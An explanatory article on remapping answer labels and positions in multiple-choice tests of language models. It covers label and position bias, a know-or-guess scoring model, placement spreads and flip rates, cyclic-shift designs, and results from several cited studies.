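# Relabelling answer options to separate knowledge from test-taking strategy in multiple-choice tests of language models

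## How a model can score on a multiple-choice test without knowing the answers

Multiple-choice tests are among the most common ways to measure what a large language model knows. A model's score is the share of questions for which it picks the correct answer from a short list. The best-known such test is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and a model that guesses at random gets about 25% of them right.

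A model can choose the correct answer for reasons unrelated to the subject. For example, a model that answers A whenever it is unsure gets a point each time A is right. Remapping means showing the same options under different labels and updating the answer key to match. It helps testers find out how much of a score comes from such habits.

### The parts of an item and the reading of an answer

A test item consists of a question and several candidate answers, called options. Each option has a position in the list and a label in front of it, usually A, B, C or D. The key records which option is correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) defines an item as a question, a set of answer choices and one correct member of that set. This definition omits labels and positions because they belong to the display of the item, but the model only receives the item as displayed.

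The tester also has to decide what counts as the model's answer, and there are three usual ways.

First-token reading infers a language model's answer from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Hendrycks and colleagues ended each prompt with the word "Answer", compared the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, and took the most probable one as the model's choice. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), this suited older models, which followed instructions too poorly for anyone to interpret their free text. The method requires access to the probabilities, which commercial services rarely give, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values.

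Alternatively, the tester lets the model write and takes the letter it produces as its answer. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, whose probabilities they could not see. They compared the first token the model generated with the answer key.

In the third method, the model writes out its reasoning before choosing a letter. A person or program then has to find the intended letter in the text.

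Different ways of reading a model's answer can give different results for the same model. Molfese and colleagues had four people read 1,000 responses from eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, then measured how well automatic readings agreed with the human ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. First-token reading scored 94.1 when the prompt required a fixed answer format, but only 74.7 when the models could answer freely. For reasoned answers, a pattern-matching program scored 84.3 and a language model trained to extract answers scored about 90, compared with 97 between the human readers. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token reading shows more label bias than the written answers of the same instruction-tuned models. Part of an apparent label bias may therefore come from the reading method, so testers who report such a bias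 should state which method they used.

### What a remapping changes

A model's choice can depend on an option's text, label or position, but only the text is relevant to the question. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an item that asks which element is most common among the Jovian planets (Jupiter and the other giant planets). The answer is hydrogen, but a model could choose that option because of its label or position without knowing the answer.

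| Label | Original item | Remapped item |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hydrogen | Carbon |
| B | Helium | Oxygen |
| C | Carbon | Hydrogen |
| D | Oxygen | Helium |
| Key | A | C |

The question and the four option texts are the same in both versions, and hydrogen is still correct. The label and position of each option have changed, so the correct letter is now C instead of A. A model that picks hydrogen because of its text answers A and then C, and is right both times. A model that always answers A is also right on the original item but picks carbon on the second version, so only the second version distinguishes the two models.

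In this remapping, label and position moved together, as they do in most tests. Carbon became both A and the first option, so the second model might favour either the letter A or the first position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same limitation for its own test, which moved the correct answer through all four places. Separating the two effects requires changing label and position independently. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), for instance, reorders the options in one condition, and in another keeps the order but replaces the letters with numbers or reversed letters. Researchers disagree about which effect matters more. Zheng and colleagues mainly blame the label, but *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) judges one of their central experiments inconclusive. Most of what follows doesn't depend on the distinction, so "label preference" will mean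 a tendency to choose a particular label or position regardless of which option is there.

### The know-or-guess model

A simple piece of arithmetic shows what a label preference does to a score. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and gets all of those right. On the rest it ignores the options and guesses labels with fixed probabilities p_A, p_B, p_C and p_D, which add up to 1. Let s_A be the share of questions whose correct answer is at A, and so on for the other labels. If the questions the model does not know have the same mix of correct labels as the whole test, then on average

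accuracy = k + (1 − k) × (s_A·p_A + s_B·p_B + s_C·p_C + s_D·p_D).

The sum in brackets is the success rate of guessing, which depends only on how closely the model's guessing habit matches the answer key.

A model that knows nothing and always answers A has k = 0 and p_A = 1, so its accuracy equals s_A, the share of questions whose answer is A. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, comes close to this. Moore and colleagues gave it MMLU with first-token reading and no solved examples in the prompt, and it scored 23.1%. Averaged over the 57 subjects, the correct answer is A in 23.1% of questions, B in 24.5%, C in 25.4% and D in 27.0%.

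The exact match should not carry too much weight. It depends on averaging by subject (pooled over all the test questions, Zheng and colleagues put the share of A at 22.9%), and GPT-2 did not answer A quite every time. The better evidence is what Moore and colleagues found when they split the questions by correct label: GPT-2 was right almost always where the answer was A and almost never elsewhere. Nor is 23.1% just an unlucky run of random guesses. On a test this long, the score of an evenly random guesser has a standard error of less than half a percentage point. (Hendrycks and colleagues list GPT-2 at 32.4% on MMLU, but they had first fine-tuned it on question-answering data.)

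A model with no knowledge and a fixed label habit would score between 22.9% (always A) and 26.9% (always D) on the pooled MMLU key. The three smaller GPT-3 models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, all within that range. Correct answers are less evenly spread across the labels in single subject areas. In the social sciences, D is correct 31.1% of the time and A only 21.7%, so two models with no knowledge could score more than nine points apart. Label habits matter most on tests that are hard for the model, because they affect only the share of questions it can't answer from knowledge, 1 − k. The pooled gap between always-A and always-D is 2.4 points at k = 0.4 and 0.4 points at k = 0.9.

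The bracketed sum can also be far larger than this. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built 1,000 questions and their options from random words, and chose each correct answer at random. There is nothing to know, so k is 0. They put five solved examples in each prompt and moved the correct option to the same chosen position in the examples and the test questions. All 13 models averaged at least 40%, and some had median scores above 95%. In the formula, one s was close to 1, and the examples showed the model which one. Some models cited the answers to the examples in their written reasoning.

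The know-or-guess model is a simplification. A language model can partly know an answer, or it can consistently choose the same wrong option wherever it appears, which the formula doesn't account for. Still, some evidence supports the idea that models fall back on a habit when their knowledge runs out. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) studied 41 model checkpoints on 12 benchmarks and recorded when reordering the options changed the chosen option. The changes were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options were close in probability.

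### What a balanced key does, and what human testers learned

The obvious fix is to balance the key, so that each label is correct equally often. With every s equal to 1/4, the sum becomes (p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D)/4, which is 1/4 whatever the habit. No label preference can then beat chance, so the habit no longer distorts comparisons between models, at least under the know-or-guess assumptions. But answers chosen by habit still add to the score. A model that answers A to everything gets 25%, and accuracy becomes k + (1 − k)/4, so a model that knows 40% of the answers scores 55%.

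Human testing had the same problem much earlier. People who write questions tend to put the correct answer in the middle of the list, and people who guess tend to choose the middle. *Guess where*, a study of both groups, found that they preferred middle positions to extreme ones by up to 3 or 4 to 1. Language models that write test questions also favor certain positions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. If a model takes a test written by a model that favors the same position, its guesses could well beat chance.

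Testing agencies responded by balancing their answer keys, often in secret, and some did more than equalize how often each position was correct. Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002), in *Seek Whence*, examined ten published SATs, the American college admission test, and found no run of more than three correct answers in the same position. They also showed that test-takers can exploit a balanced key by answering the questions they know, counting which position they have used least, and choosing that position for all the rest. In their simulations, this strategy added 10 to 16 points to a verbal SAT score. A model can't use this strategy when each question comes in a separate prompt, because it has no running count, but it could if the tester put a whole section into one prompt.

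Bar-Hillel and Attali advised placing correct answers at random instead. If the key is random and each question has n options, any guessing habit succeeds with probability 1/n on each question, and examinees gain nothing by learning how the testers made the key. On a short four-option test, correct answers may be spread unevenly across the options by chance, so someone who always guesses A may score a little above or below 25%, whereas an exactly balanced key would give them exactly 25%.

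The other traditional remedy is the correction for guessing, or formula scoring. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, describes it as subtracting a proportion of the wrong answers from the right ones. The SAT that Bar-Hillel and Attali studied gave one point for a correct answer, took away a quarter of a point for an error, and gave nothing for a blank. Most of its questions had five options. With four options the matching penalty is a third of a point, and the expected score per question under the know-or-guess model is

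k + (1 − k) × (1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3) = k.

On average, the points gained and lost by guessing cancel, so the score reflects only knowledge. Human examinees facing the penalty for wrong answers also had to decide whether to answer when unsure. *To Guess or Not to Guess* showed that for someone maximising their expected score, answering is never worse than leaving a blank.

That question does not arise for a language model under first-token reading, because the method always yields a label. The correction then only rescales accuracy, to (4 × accuracy − 1)/3. It leaves the ranking of models unchanged, and it gives k only if guesses succeed a quarter of the time, which is in doubt. GPT-2's 23.1% on MMLU is corrected to −2.5%, while a model that answers D to every social science question without knowing any of the answers gets +8.1%. *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests* (Bar-Hillel, Budescu and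 Attali, 2004) objects more generally that test-makers cannot tell lucky guesses from knowledge, and that neither formula scoring nor key balancing solves the problem.

A tester wants a score that rises with k and does not change with the guessing probabilities. One run of a test cannot provide this because it gives a single accuracy figure, while the know-or-guess model has four unknowns: k and three of the guessing probabilities (the fourth follows from the rest). Unlike most human test-takers, a language model can take the same test again with no memory of the first attempt. Each new labelling of the same options changes the s values in a known way and gives another equation in the same unknowns. Moore and colleagues used this approach with excluded-label variants, versions of MMLU in which the correct option never has one chosen label. Any such method changes only labels and positions,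 so a clue in the wording of an option moves with the option and is counted in k.

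## Measuring whether a model prefers certain labels or positions

Each remapped version of a test requires another full run of the model, so a tester can first use a sample of questions to see whether the model has a label preference large enough to matter. The tester can give the model a prompt with no basis for choosing an option, put the correct option at each label in turn, and repeat one ordering unchanged. Other effects can look like a label preference in any one of these checks, so they work best together.

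### A prompt with nothing to choose between

If all four options are identical, any preference a model shows among them must come from the labels or their places in the list. Moore and colleagues built such a prompt by replacing the text of each option with the word "choice". The prompt contains an instruction to select an answer, the four identical options, and the words "the best answer choice is (", so the next token should be a letter. They kept these few words of instruction because a model with no context might produce "A" as the English article.

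They wrote the prompt in all 24 orders of the four letters and averaged each letter's probability over the 24. Each letter appears in each position in six of the orders. If the effects of letter and position simply add up, a preference for the first position therefore raises every letter's average by the same amount, and any remaining differences come from the letters. A tester can also average the same 24 results by position, which cancels the effect of the letters and leaves the effect of position.

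All five models in the study preferred A on this prompt. They were GPT-2 and four open models from 2023 and 2024, none much larger than 10 billion parameters. The preference did not always carry over to real questions. For GPT-2, Mistral and SOLAR, accuracy on MMLU closely followed the probability they gave the correct letter on the empty prompt, but for the two LLaMA models the relation was not significant.

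The placeholder text can also introduce a preference. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that the placeholder "N/A" pushed GPT-J, an open model, slightly towards one of the answer classes, while the same number of random English words did not. Trying several placeholders is an easy precaution.

Moore and colleagues relied on token probabilities, which not every tester can see. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, instead sent thousands of prompts asking the model to pick one of several random letter strings, and counted how often it chose each position. The random-word questions of Nowak and colleagues could serve the same purpose, but only without solved examples in the prompt, because a tester could easily mistake a pattern copied from the examples for a built-in preference.

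### The correct option at each label in turn

The next check uses real questions. The tester puts the correct option of every question at A and runs the test, then does the same for B, C and D. This gives four placement accuracies, and the gap between the highest and the lowest is the spread. In each run the whole key sits at one label, so the know-or-guess model predicts

placement accuracy at A = k + (1 − k) × p_A,

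and likewise for the other labels. Subtracting the lowest from the highest removes the first k:

spread = (1 − k) × (highest p − lowest p).

Suppose that when a model doesn't know the answer, it guesses A 70% of the time and each of the other three labels 10% of the time. If it knows 30% of the answers, the spread is 42 points. If it knows 90%, the spread is only 6 points. A small spread can therefore mean that the model has no preference, or just that it rarely has to guess. This is a reason to run the check on the test in question rather than rely on a result from an easier one.

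Ok and colleagues give an example of a question that contributes to the spread. They asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, which type of energy a radiator gives off. With "heat" at A, the model answered A. When they moved "heat" to B, C and D in turn, it still answered A each time, although it gave "heat" between 32% and 44% of the probability. Phi-3-mini partly knew the answer, a case the know-or-guess model leaves out, but its choice depended on the label.

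If a test is run only once, differences in accuracy between the questions with answer A, answer B and so on may reflect differences in the questions rather than a preference for certain labels. In a sample of 1,140 questions from MMLU, Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found 41 whose correct answer was of the "all of the above" type, and 37 of them had that answer at D. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini got 77.4% of the D questions right, and 82.6% once these were removed. Much of its apparent aversion to D was therefore difficulty with one type of question. Placement runs take more computation but avoid this problem, because they test the same questions with the correct answer at every label.

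Comparing total scores across ordinary reshuffles doesn't reveal a preference either, because even a strong one barely changes the total when the answer key is roughly balanced. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) tested a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. The model answered 1,987 cybersecurity questions with the options in four orders, moving every option along one place each time. Its accuracy varied by only 0.8 points, but on 37.4% of the questions it did not choose the same option all four times.

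That last figure is a flip rate, the share of questions on which the chosen option changes when the options are reordered. It should be reported with the spread, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the placement accuracies. When Hanna and Feng told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering MMLU questions, the standard deviation of its four placement accuracies fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points, but its flip rate fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%. The model did about equally well wherever the correct answer was placed, yet reordering the options still changed its answer to more than half the questions.

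### Label or position

*PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from scientific papers and reports that the system chose D on 22 of 50 questions. Because the letters were in alphabetical order, D was always last, so the result can't show whether the system favoured the letter or the position. Most placement tests have the same problem.

Printing the letters out of order separates a preference for a label from a preference for a position. The commercial model that Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares tested chose the first option, labelled A, 34.8% of the time, although that option was correct only 26.6% of the time. When they shuffled the letters across positions, the model chose the first position 30.5% of the time and the letter A 31.2% of the time. With abstract symbols instead of letters, it chose the first position 36.1% of the time. They conclude that the preference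 is mainly for position. The results with symbols support them, since the preference persisted without any letters, but the results with shuffled letters look more like an even split between position and label.

Evidence from other models is mixed too. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that small models that favoured A switched to favouring I when the label I replaced B, so the letter clearly mattered for them. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) found more of a position effect in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model chose the first option 9 or 10% of the time whether the labels were Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits, although its preference for the last option varied from 31% to 48% depending on the labels.

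The distinction matters mainly for the choice of replacement labels, and much less for the decision whether to remap at all.

### Spreads in current models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) ran the placement check on eight models. They ranged from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and included OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For every MMLU question, the study placed the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn, with the letters in alphabetical order, which made 56,168 prompts per run. Each model answered either directly or after the instruction "Let's think step by step", and with either no solved examples or five. The table gives the spreads in percentage points.

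| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
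| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

A spread can't be negative, so chance alone produces a small one. For a model that is right 80% of the time, four independent samples of this size would differ by about 0.7 points on average. Most of the spreads in the table are well above that.

The largest spread by far was 56.9 points, for Qwen3-1.7B, which did best when the correct answer was at A and worst when it was at B. The solved examples must partly explain this, since the same model had a spread of 15.3 points without them. They also raised DeepSeek-V3.2's spread from 1.6 to 10.1 points. Li and colleagues suspect that this can happen when some letters are correct more often than others in the examples, which would fit what Nowak and colleagues saw with random words.

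Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models have less position bias. Their smallest model had the most, but among the others, the bias in direct answers did not fall steadily with size. Qwen3-235B had a larger spread than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 a larger one than its predecessor. Step-by-step reasoning had a more consistent effect. Without worked examples, it reduced the spread in six of the eight models, and DeepSeek-V4's fell from 8.1 to 1.5. GPT-5.2's spread stayed at 3.6, and rose to 8.1 when the model also had five worked examples, for no obvious reason.

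Outside English the spreads were often much larger. Li and colleagues used translations of MMLU into four languages, with 1,425 questions in each, and let the models reason step by step. GPT-5.2 had a spread of 20.8 points in Chinese, 6.0 in both Arabic and Japanese, and 4.1 in Spanish. Qwen3-32B went from 2.9 in English to 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4 stayed at or below 3.4 in every language. Chance can account for about two points in samples this small, so small differences mean little, but chance can't explain spreads of 20 or 30 points.

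Li and colleagues also tried the thinking modes of the two DeepSeek models, in which the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more even across the four labels. DeepSeek-V4 was already nearly even, so it had little to gain, and its accuracy fell. They describe thinking models as nearly immune to position bias, which is a broad claim to base on two models from one developer.

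Some evidence suggests that reasoning before answering can increase position bias rather than reduce it. When *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked four small models to explain their reasoning before making economic choices, the estimated position bias grew in three of them and reversed direction in the fourth. Those choices had no correct answer, so the result may not apply to knowledge questions, where reasoning may help a model find the answer instead of guessing.

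Capable models can also have strong preferences that an easy test hardly reveals. Ovcharov took 400 questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges, showed models only the answer options, and placed the correct one in each position in turn. If a model ignored the wording of the options, its accuracy at each position would equal the rate at which it picks that position, and the four accuracies would add up to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time when the correct option was at A and 65.0% when it was at D, a spread of 52.8 points. Its four accuracies added up to 143%, so the wording also helped it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the spread was only 8.5 points.

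Models also differ in which letter they prefer. On a larger set of these exam questions, again shown only the options, in their published order, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose B 59% of the time and Mistral Large 3 chose D 43% of the time. GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b spread their choices almost evenly. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, some models did worse when the correct answer was at D. Moore and colleagues saw a preference for A in every model they tested, but it isn't safe to assume that newer models share it.

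Large spreads are still normal for smaller open models when the answer is read from the first token. Ok and colleagues report an average spread of 16.7 points for the open models they tested, which have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on benchmarks with at least three options.

### Asking the same question twice

A model may give different answers to the same prompt. If the tester reorders the options between the two calls, this variation looks like an effect of order. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model always choose its most probable token, does not fully prevent the variation. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) notes that commercial services can still give different answers at that setting, and repeats some prompts with the options in the same order to measure how much the answers vary.

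Testers who run a model on their own machines have more control, but they should still check whether repeated runs give the same answers. *Exact on Paper* (2026) reports that restarting the same serving software with the same settings changed 3.0% of the answers. No answers changed in a mode that keeps the calculation independent of how the software groups incoming requests.

Ok and colleagues ran the repeat check on three closed OpenAI models. They took 535 MMLU questions from five subjects, asked for a one-letter reply, and presented each question in four rotations, repeating the first. They then counted how often answers differed between two calls with the same ordering and between two calls with different orderings.

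| Model | Same ordering, two calls | Different orderings, two calls | Flip rate over all four orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| gpt-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

gpt-6-luna depends less on the order of the options than its flip rate of 34.2% suggests, because it also changed its answer on 16.8% of the questions (about 90 of the 535) when the prompt was unchanged. Reordering the options raised that to 21.0% (about 112 questions). Of the three differences, only this one of 4.2 points is clearly more than chance. Ok and colleagues detected no preference for any label in any of these models.

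Comparing identical calls with reordered ones is only fair if both sets have the same number of calls. Four calls have more chances to disagree than two, so comparing the flip rate over four orderings with that of a single repeat would exaggerate the effect of order. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares made four identical calls and four rotated ones, and mixed the calls together so that repeats of a question never directly followed each other. On the cybersecurity questions, 9.2% of the answers varied over identical calls and 37.4% over rotations. On biology questions, the figures were 2.4% and 10.6%. Order caused most of the instability in this model, while ordinary variation caused most of it in the three OpenAI models, and a tester can't know in advance which pattern a new model will follow.

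Run-to-run variation is mainly a problem for flip rates and other results that depend on individual questions. Most of it averages out in a total score. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* ran 899 questions 20 times on each of eight models, and the largest standard deviation in accuracy was 0.43 points.

### When remapping is worth its cost

A trial needs a few hundred questions from the actual test, each shown once with the correct option at each of the four labels, plus one repeat. That is five calls per question, or 2,500 calls for 500 questions. The trial should use the same prompt, solved examples and method of reading the answer as the full test, since all of these can change the spread.

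If reordering changes the answers no more often than repeating does, and the spread is within the range of chance, remapping has little to correct. The spread also can't be larger than the flip rate, because a model that always chooses the same option on a question is either right under all four labels or wrong under all four. For gpt-6.1-sol, moving every correct answer to a single letter could therefore shift accuracy on those 535 questions by at most 3.6 points. Extra calls to a model like gpt-6-luna would be more useful for repeating questions than for reordering their options.

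If reordering has an effect, the placement accuracies show how much it changes the score. Accuracy on the original test is roughly their average, weighted by how often each label is correct. Suppose a model scores 56.9 points higher when the correct answer is at A than when it is at any other label. On MMLU, A is correct in 22.9% of the questions, compared with 25% in a balanced key, so the model loses about 0.021 × 56.9 = 1.2 points. This loss is small for such an extreme preference, and balancing the key would remove it without any extra runs. In the social science questions, where D is correct 31.1% of the time, a model with the same preference for D would gain about 3.5 points.

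Remapping is worthwhile when an effect of this size could change the conclusion, such as the ranking of two models a few points apart. It is also worthwhile when the tester wants to estimate k or report which individual questions a model can answer, because a balanced key does not remove lucky guesses. Current evidence suggests that this applies most to small open models, direct answers without reasoning, languages other than English, and tests on which the model often has to guess. For a leading model that reasons before it answers, on an English test whose answers it mostly knows, one ordering with a random key and one repeat will usually be enough.

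## Choosing and building the remapped versions

Four options have 24 possible orders, and a tester has to choose which to show. Showing all 24 for each of the 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set would take 337,008 calls, six times as many as showing four orders. Ten options have more than 3.6 million orders, too many to test in full. Smaller sets of orders need far fewer calls, but each leaves some effects of option order uncancelled.

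| Orderings shown | Calls per question | Balanced set? | What it cancels | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 24 | Yes | Preferences for labels and positions, effects of neighbouring options | No average effect of order |
| Four cyclic shifts | 4 | Yes | Preferences for labels and positions | Effects of neighbouring options |
| An order and its reversal | 2 | No | A steady preference for earlier or later places | A preference for the ends or the middle |
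| Correct option swapped into each place | 4 | Only for the correct option | The effect of a preference on average accuracy | Its effect on which wrong option the model picks |
| One random shuffle per question | 1 | Only on average | Most of the effect on the total score | The effect on each single question |

### Comparing the sets

To make the cyclic shifts, the tester moves the first option to the end of the list and repeats this until the original order returns. This gives four versions of the question about the most common element among the Jovian planets.

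| Label | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hydrogen | Helium | Carbon | Oxygen |
| B | Helium | Carbon | Oxygen | Hydrogen |
| C | Carbon | Oxygen | Hydrogen | Helium |
| D | Oxygen | Hydrogen | Helium | Carbon |
| Key | A | D | C | B |

Across the four versions, hydrogen appears at A, D, C and B, and each of the other options also appears once at every label. If a model guesses by label, its expected number of correct answers on each question over the four versions is p_A + p_D + p_C + p_B = 1, whichever labels it prefers. Accuracy averaged over the versions is therefore k + (1 − k)/4, even if the questions the model doesn't know have an uneven mix of correct labels. The formula for a single run assumed an even mix. Sorting the same results by correct label also gives the four placement accuracies without extra runs.

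Zheng and colleagues chose cyclic shifts because the number of model calls grows with n, the number of options, instead of with n!. The shifts are also useful in training. *PEARL* (Zheng, An and colleagues, 2026) trained a video model on all four rotations of each question to discourage position bias.

Cyclic shifts keep the same neighbours together. Hydrogen stands directly before helium in three of the four versions and never directly after it. If a model tends to favour an option that follows an implausible one, the shifts won't cancel that tendency. If A to D are the original options, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB avoid the problem and still require only four versions. Each option still appears under each label once, and it directly follows each of the other options exactly once. Zheng and colleagues got similar results from other sets of four that pair each label once with each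 option, so this precaution is easy to take but probably not necessary.

Testing a question in one order and its reverse takes only two calls, but it can leave a model's preference for certain positions uncorrected. Suppose hydrogen appears at A in one version and D in the other, while helium appears at B and C. If a model guesses A and D 40% of the time each, and B and C 10% each, it picks hydrogen 40% of the time and helium 10% of the time in both versions, so averaging them doesn't remove the bias. Reversal fully corrects the bias only for questions with two options, although one method of correcting answers, described later, multiplies a model's probabilities over such pairs of orders.

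Swapping the correct option into each place gives the same average accuracy as the cyclic shifts, because the correct option appears once under each label, but the wrong options mostly keep their original labels. Helium is at B in three of the four versions, so a model that always answers B picks helium three times and hydrogen once. A tester who takes the most frequent choice as the model's answer would record helium. With cyclic shifts, the same model picks each option once, which correctly shows no preference among them. Both sets need four calls, so cyclic shifts are the better default.

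One random shuffle per question gives every option the same chance of landing at each label. Like the random key that Bar-Hillel and Attali advised, it balances the labels only on average. On a test of 200 questions, the score of a model that only guesses still has a standard error of about 3 points. A correct answer to a single question also looks the same whether the model knew it or its favourite label happened to be right. If a model knows 40% of the answers, about 27% of its correct answers are lucky guesses, but the results don't show which ones.

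### The 2024 shuffling of MMLU

In a well-known early study, *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) tested ten open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on two copies with the answer order randomly shuffled. The prompt included five solved examples. Their score, an early relative of all-correct scoring, counts a question only if the model gets it right in both the original and a shuffled copy, and averages this over the two copies.

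All ten models scored lower on this measure than on the original test. None could have scored higher, because the measure adds a second condition for an answer to count as correct. Under the know-or-guess model, a lucky guess on the original test has a one in four chance of succeeding again after a random shuffle, so the score should drop by a quarter of the original error rate, whichever labels the language model prefers. The last column of the table applies this rule to six of the models.

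| Model | Original MMLU (%) | Right in both (%) | Predicted from guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B Instruct | 80.3 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 69.0 | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 66.4 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 59.3 | 46.5 | 49.1 |
| Falcon-40B Instruct | 54.7 | 39.8 | 43.4 |
| Gemma-7B Instruct | 51.7 | 38.0 | 39.6 |

Lucky guesses account for most of the drop in scores. Across all ten models, the observed score is at most 3.6 points below the prediction, while the total drops range from 5 to 15 points. The rest must come from something the know-or-guess model leaves out, such as partial knowledge, which can lead to a right or wrong answer depending on the labels, or familiarity with the original order. The study is good evidence that one run of MMLU contains many lucky answers, but weaker evidence that shuffling makes the test harder, as its title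 suggests.

### Changing the labels themselves

A tester can also replace the letters. Zheng and colleagues tried this with gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU. They grouped the questions by correct label and measured label preference as the standard deviation of accuracy across the four groups. This was 5.5 points with ordinary capitals, 6.8 with lowercase letters, 8.1 with capitals in brackets and 3.8 with numbers, so the model evidently had preferences among the new symbols too. Each replacement also lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 1.4 points.

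New symbols can also make the task harder. In *Revisiting the Self-Consistency Challenges in Multi-Choice Question Formats*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues compared shuffling the options with replacing their labels. According to Nowak and colleagues, replacing the labels with emoji reduced accuracy more than shuffling did.

Punctuation matters as well. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on questions about images, using 48 formats that combined four sets of labels, four ways of punctuating them and three ways of separating the options. It controlled for option order with cyclic shifts. On one dataset, changing the format still moved LLaVA-OV from second-lowest to first place, a difference of nearly 50 points.

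Part of the cause was the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the letter is never a separate token. In formats where this happened, LLaVA-1.5 lost 43.4 points on average, while Qwen2.5-VL lost nothing. Format changes also affected newer models, such as GPT-5.2-mini, which scored between 67.6% and 71.8% on another dataset depending on the format. Testers should therefore keep labels and punctuation identical in every remapped version, and check that the tokenizer keeps each label as a separate token.

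A more radical change is to drop distinct labels and ask for the option's text. When Zheng and colleagues did this with gpt-3.5-turbo, the standard deviation fell from 5.5 to 1.0 and accuracy fell only from 67.2% to 66.7%. For open models they compared the probabilities of the option texts, adjusted for length. Accuracy usually fell, so they judged the method impractical.

### Dashes instead of letters: the ABCD study

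In February 2026 Nowak and colleagues proposed a version that lets the model reason before answering. They put a dash in front of every option and instruct the model to end with "the answer is" and the exact text of its choice. A program extracts that text, and a small language model turns it and each option into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The program then picks the option whose vector is closest to that of the extracted text. In their trial this added about 3% to the running time.

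They developed the method on NonsenseQA, the random-word test described earlier, whose questions have 5 to 20 words and whose options have one to six. The solved examples revealed the position of the correct option, and models differed in how they exploited this. gpt-oss-20b averaged 95.4%, and its reasoning explicitly mentioned the examples. Qwen3-8B averaged 66.7% without mentioning them. Gemma-3-27B averaged 44.4% and scored high in only some of the orderings.

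Nowak and colleagues then tested the two changes separately. Replacing letters with dashes lowered the scores somewhat, and asking for text instead of a letter lowered them more. With both changes, the average over the 13 models fell from 66.8% to 34.7%, much closer to the 25% expected by chance. gpt-oss-20b still scored 54.0%. The correct option was still in the same position each time, so a model could still use position to choose it.

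The study reports inconsistent results for one control. According to the text, the models score around 25% when the correct options keep their original random positions, but the detailed results list scores of 34% to 99% for that order with letter labels. No model can score 99% on a random key, so those runs probably contained a pattern too.

Nowak and colleagues moved the correct option in five real benchmarks and compared how much accuracy varied with dashes and with letters as labels. Their variance ratio divides the variance with dashes by the variance with letters, so a value below 1 means accuracy varied less with dashes. The geometric mean of the ratio over all models and benchmarks was 0.33, a threefold reduction in variance. The accuracies below are averages over the 13 models and all orderings.

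| Benchmark | Variance ratio | Accuracy with letters (%) | Accuracy with dashes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.11 | 79.3 | 74.7 |
| INCLUDE (exams in four European languages) | 0.23 | 67.6 | 64.3 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.33 | 90.9 | 88.7 |
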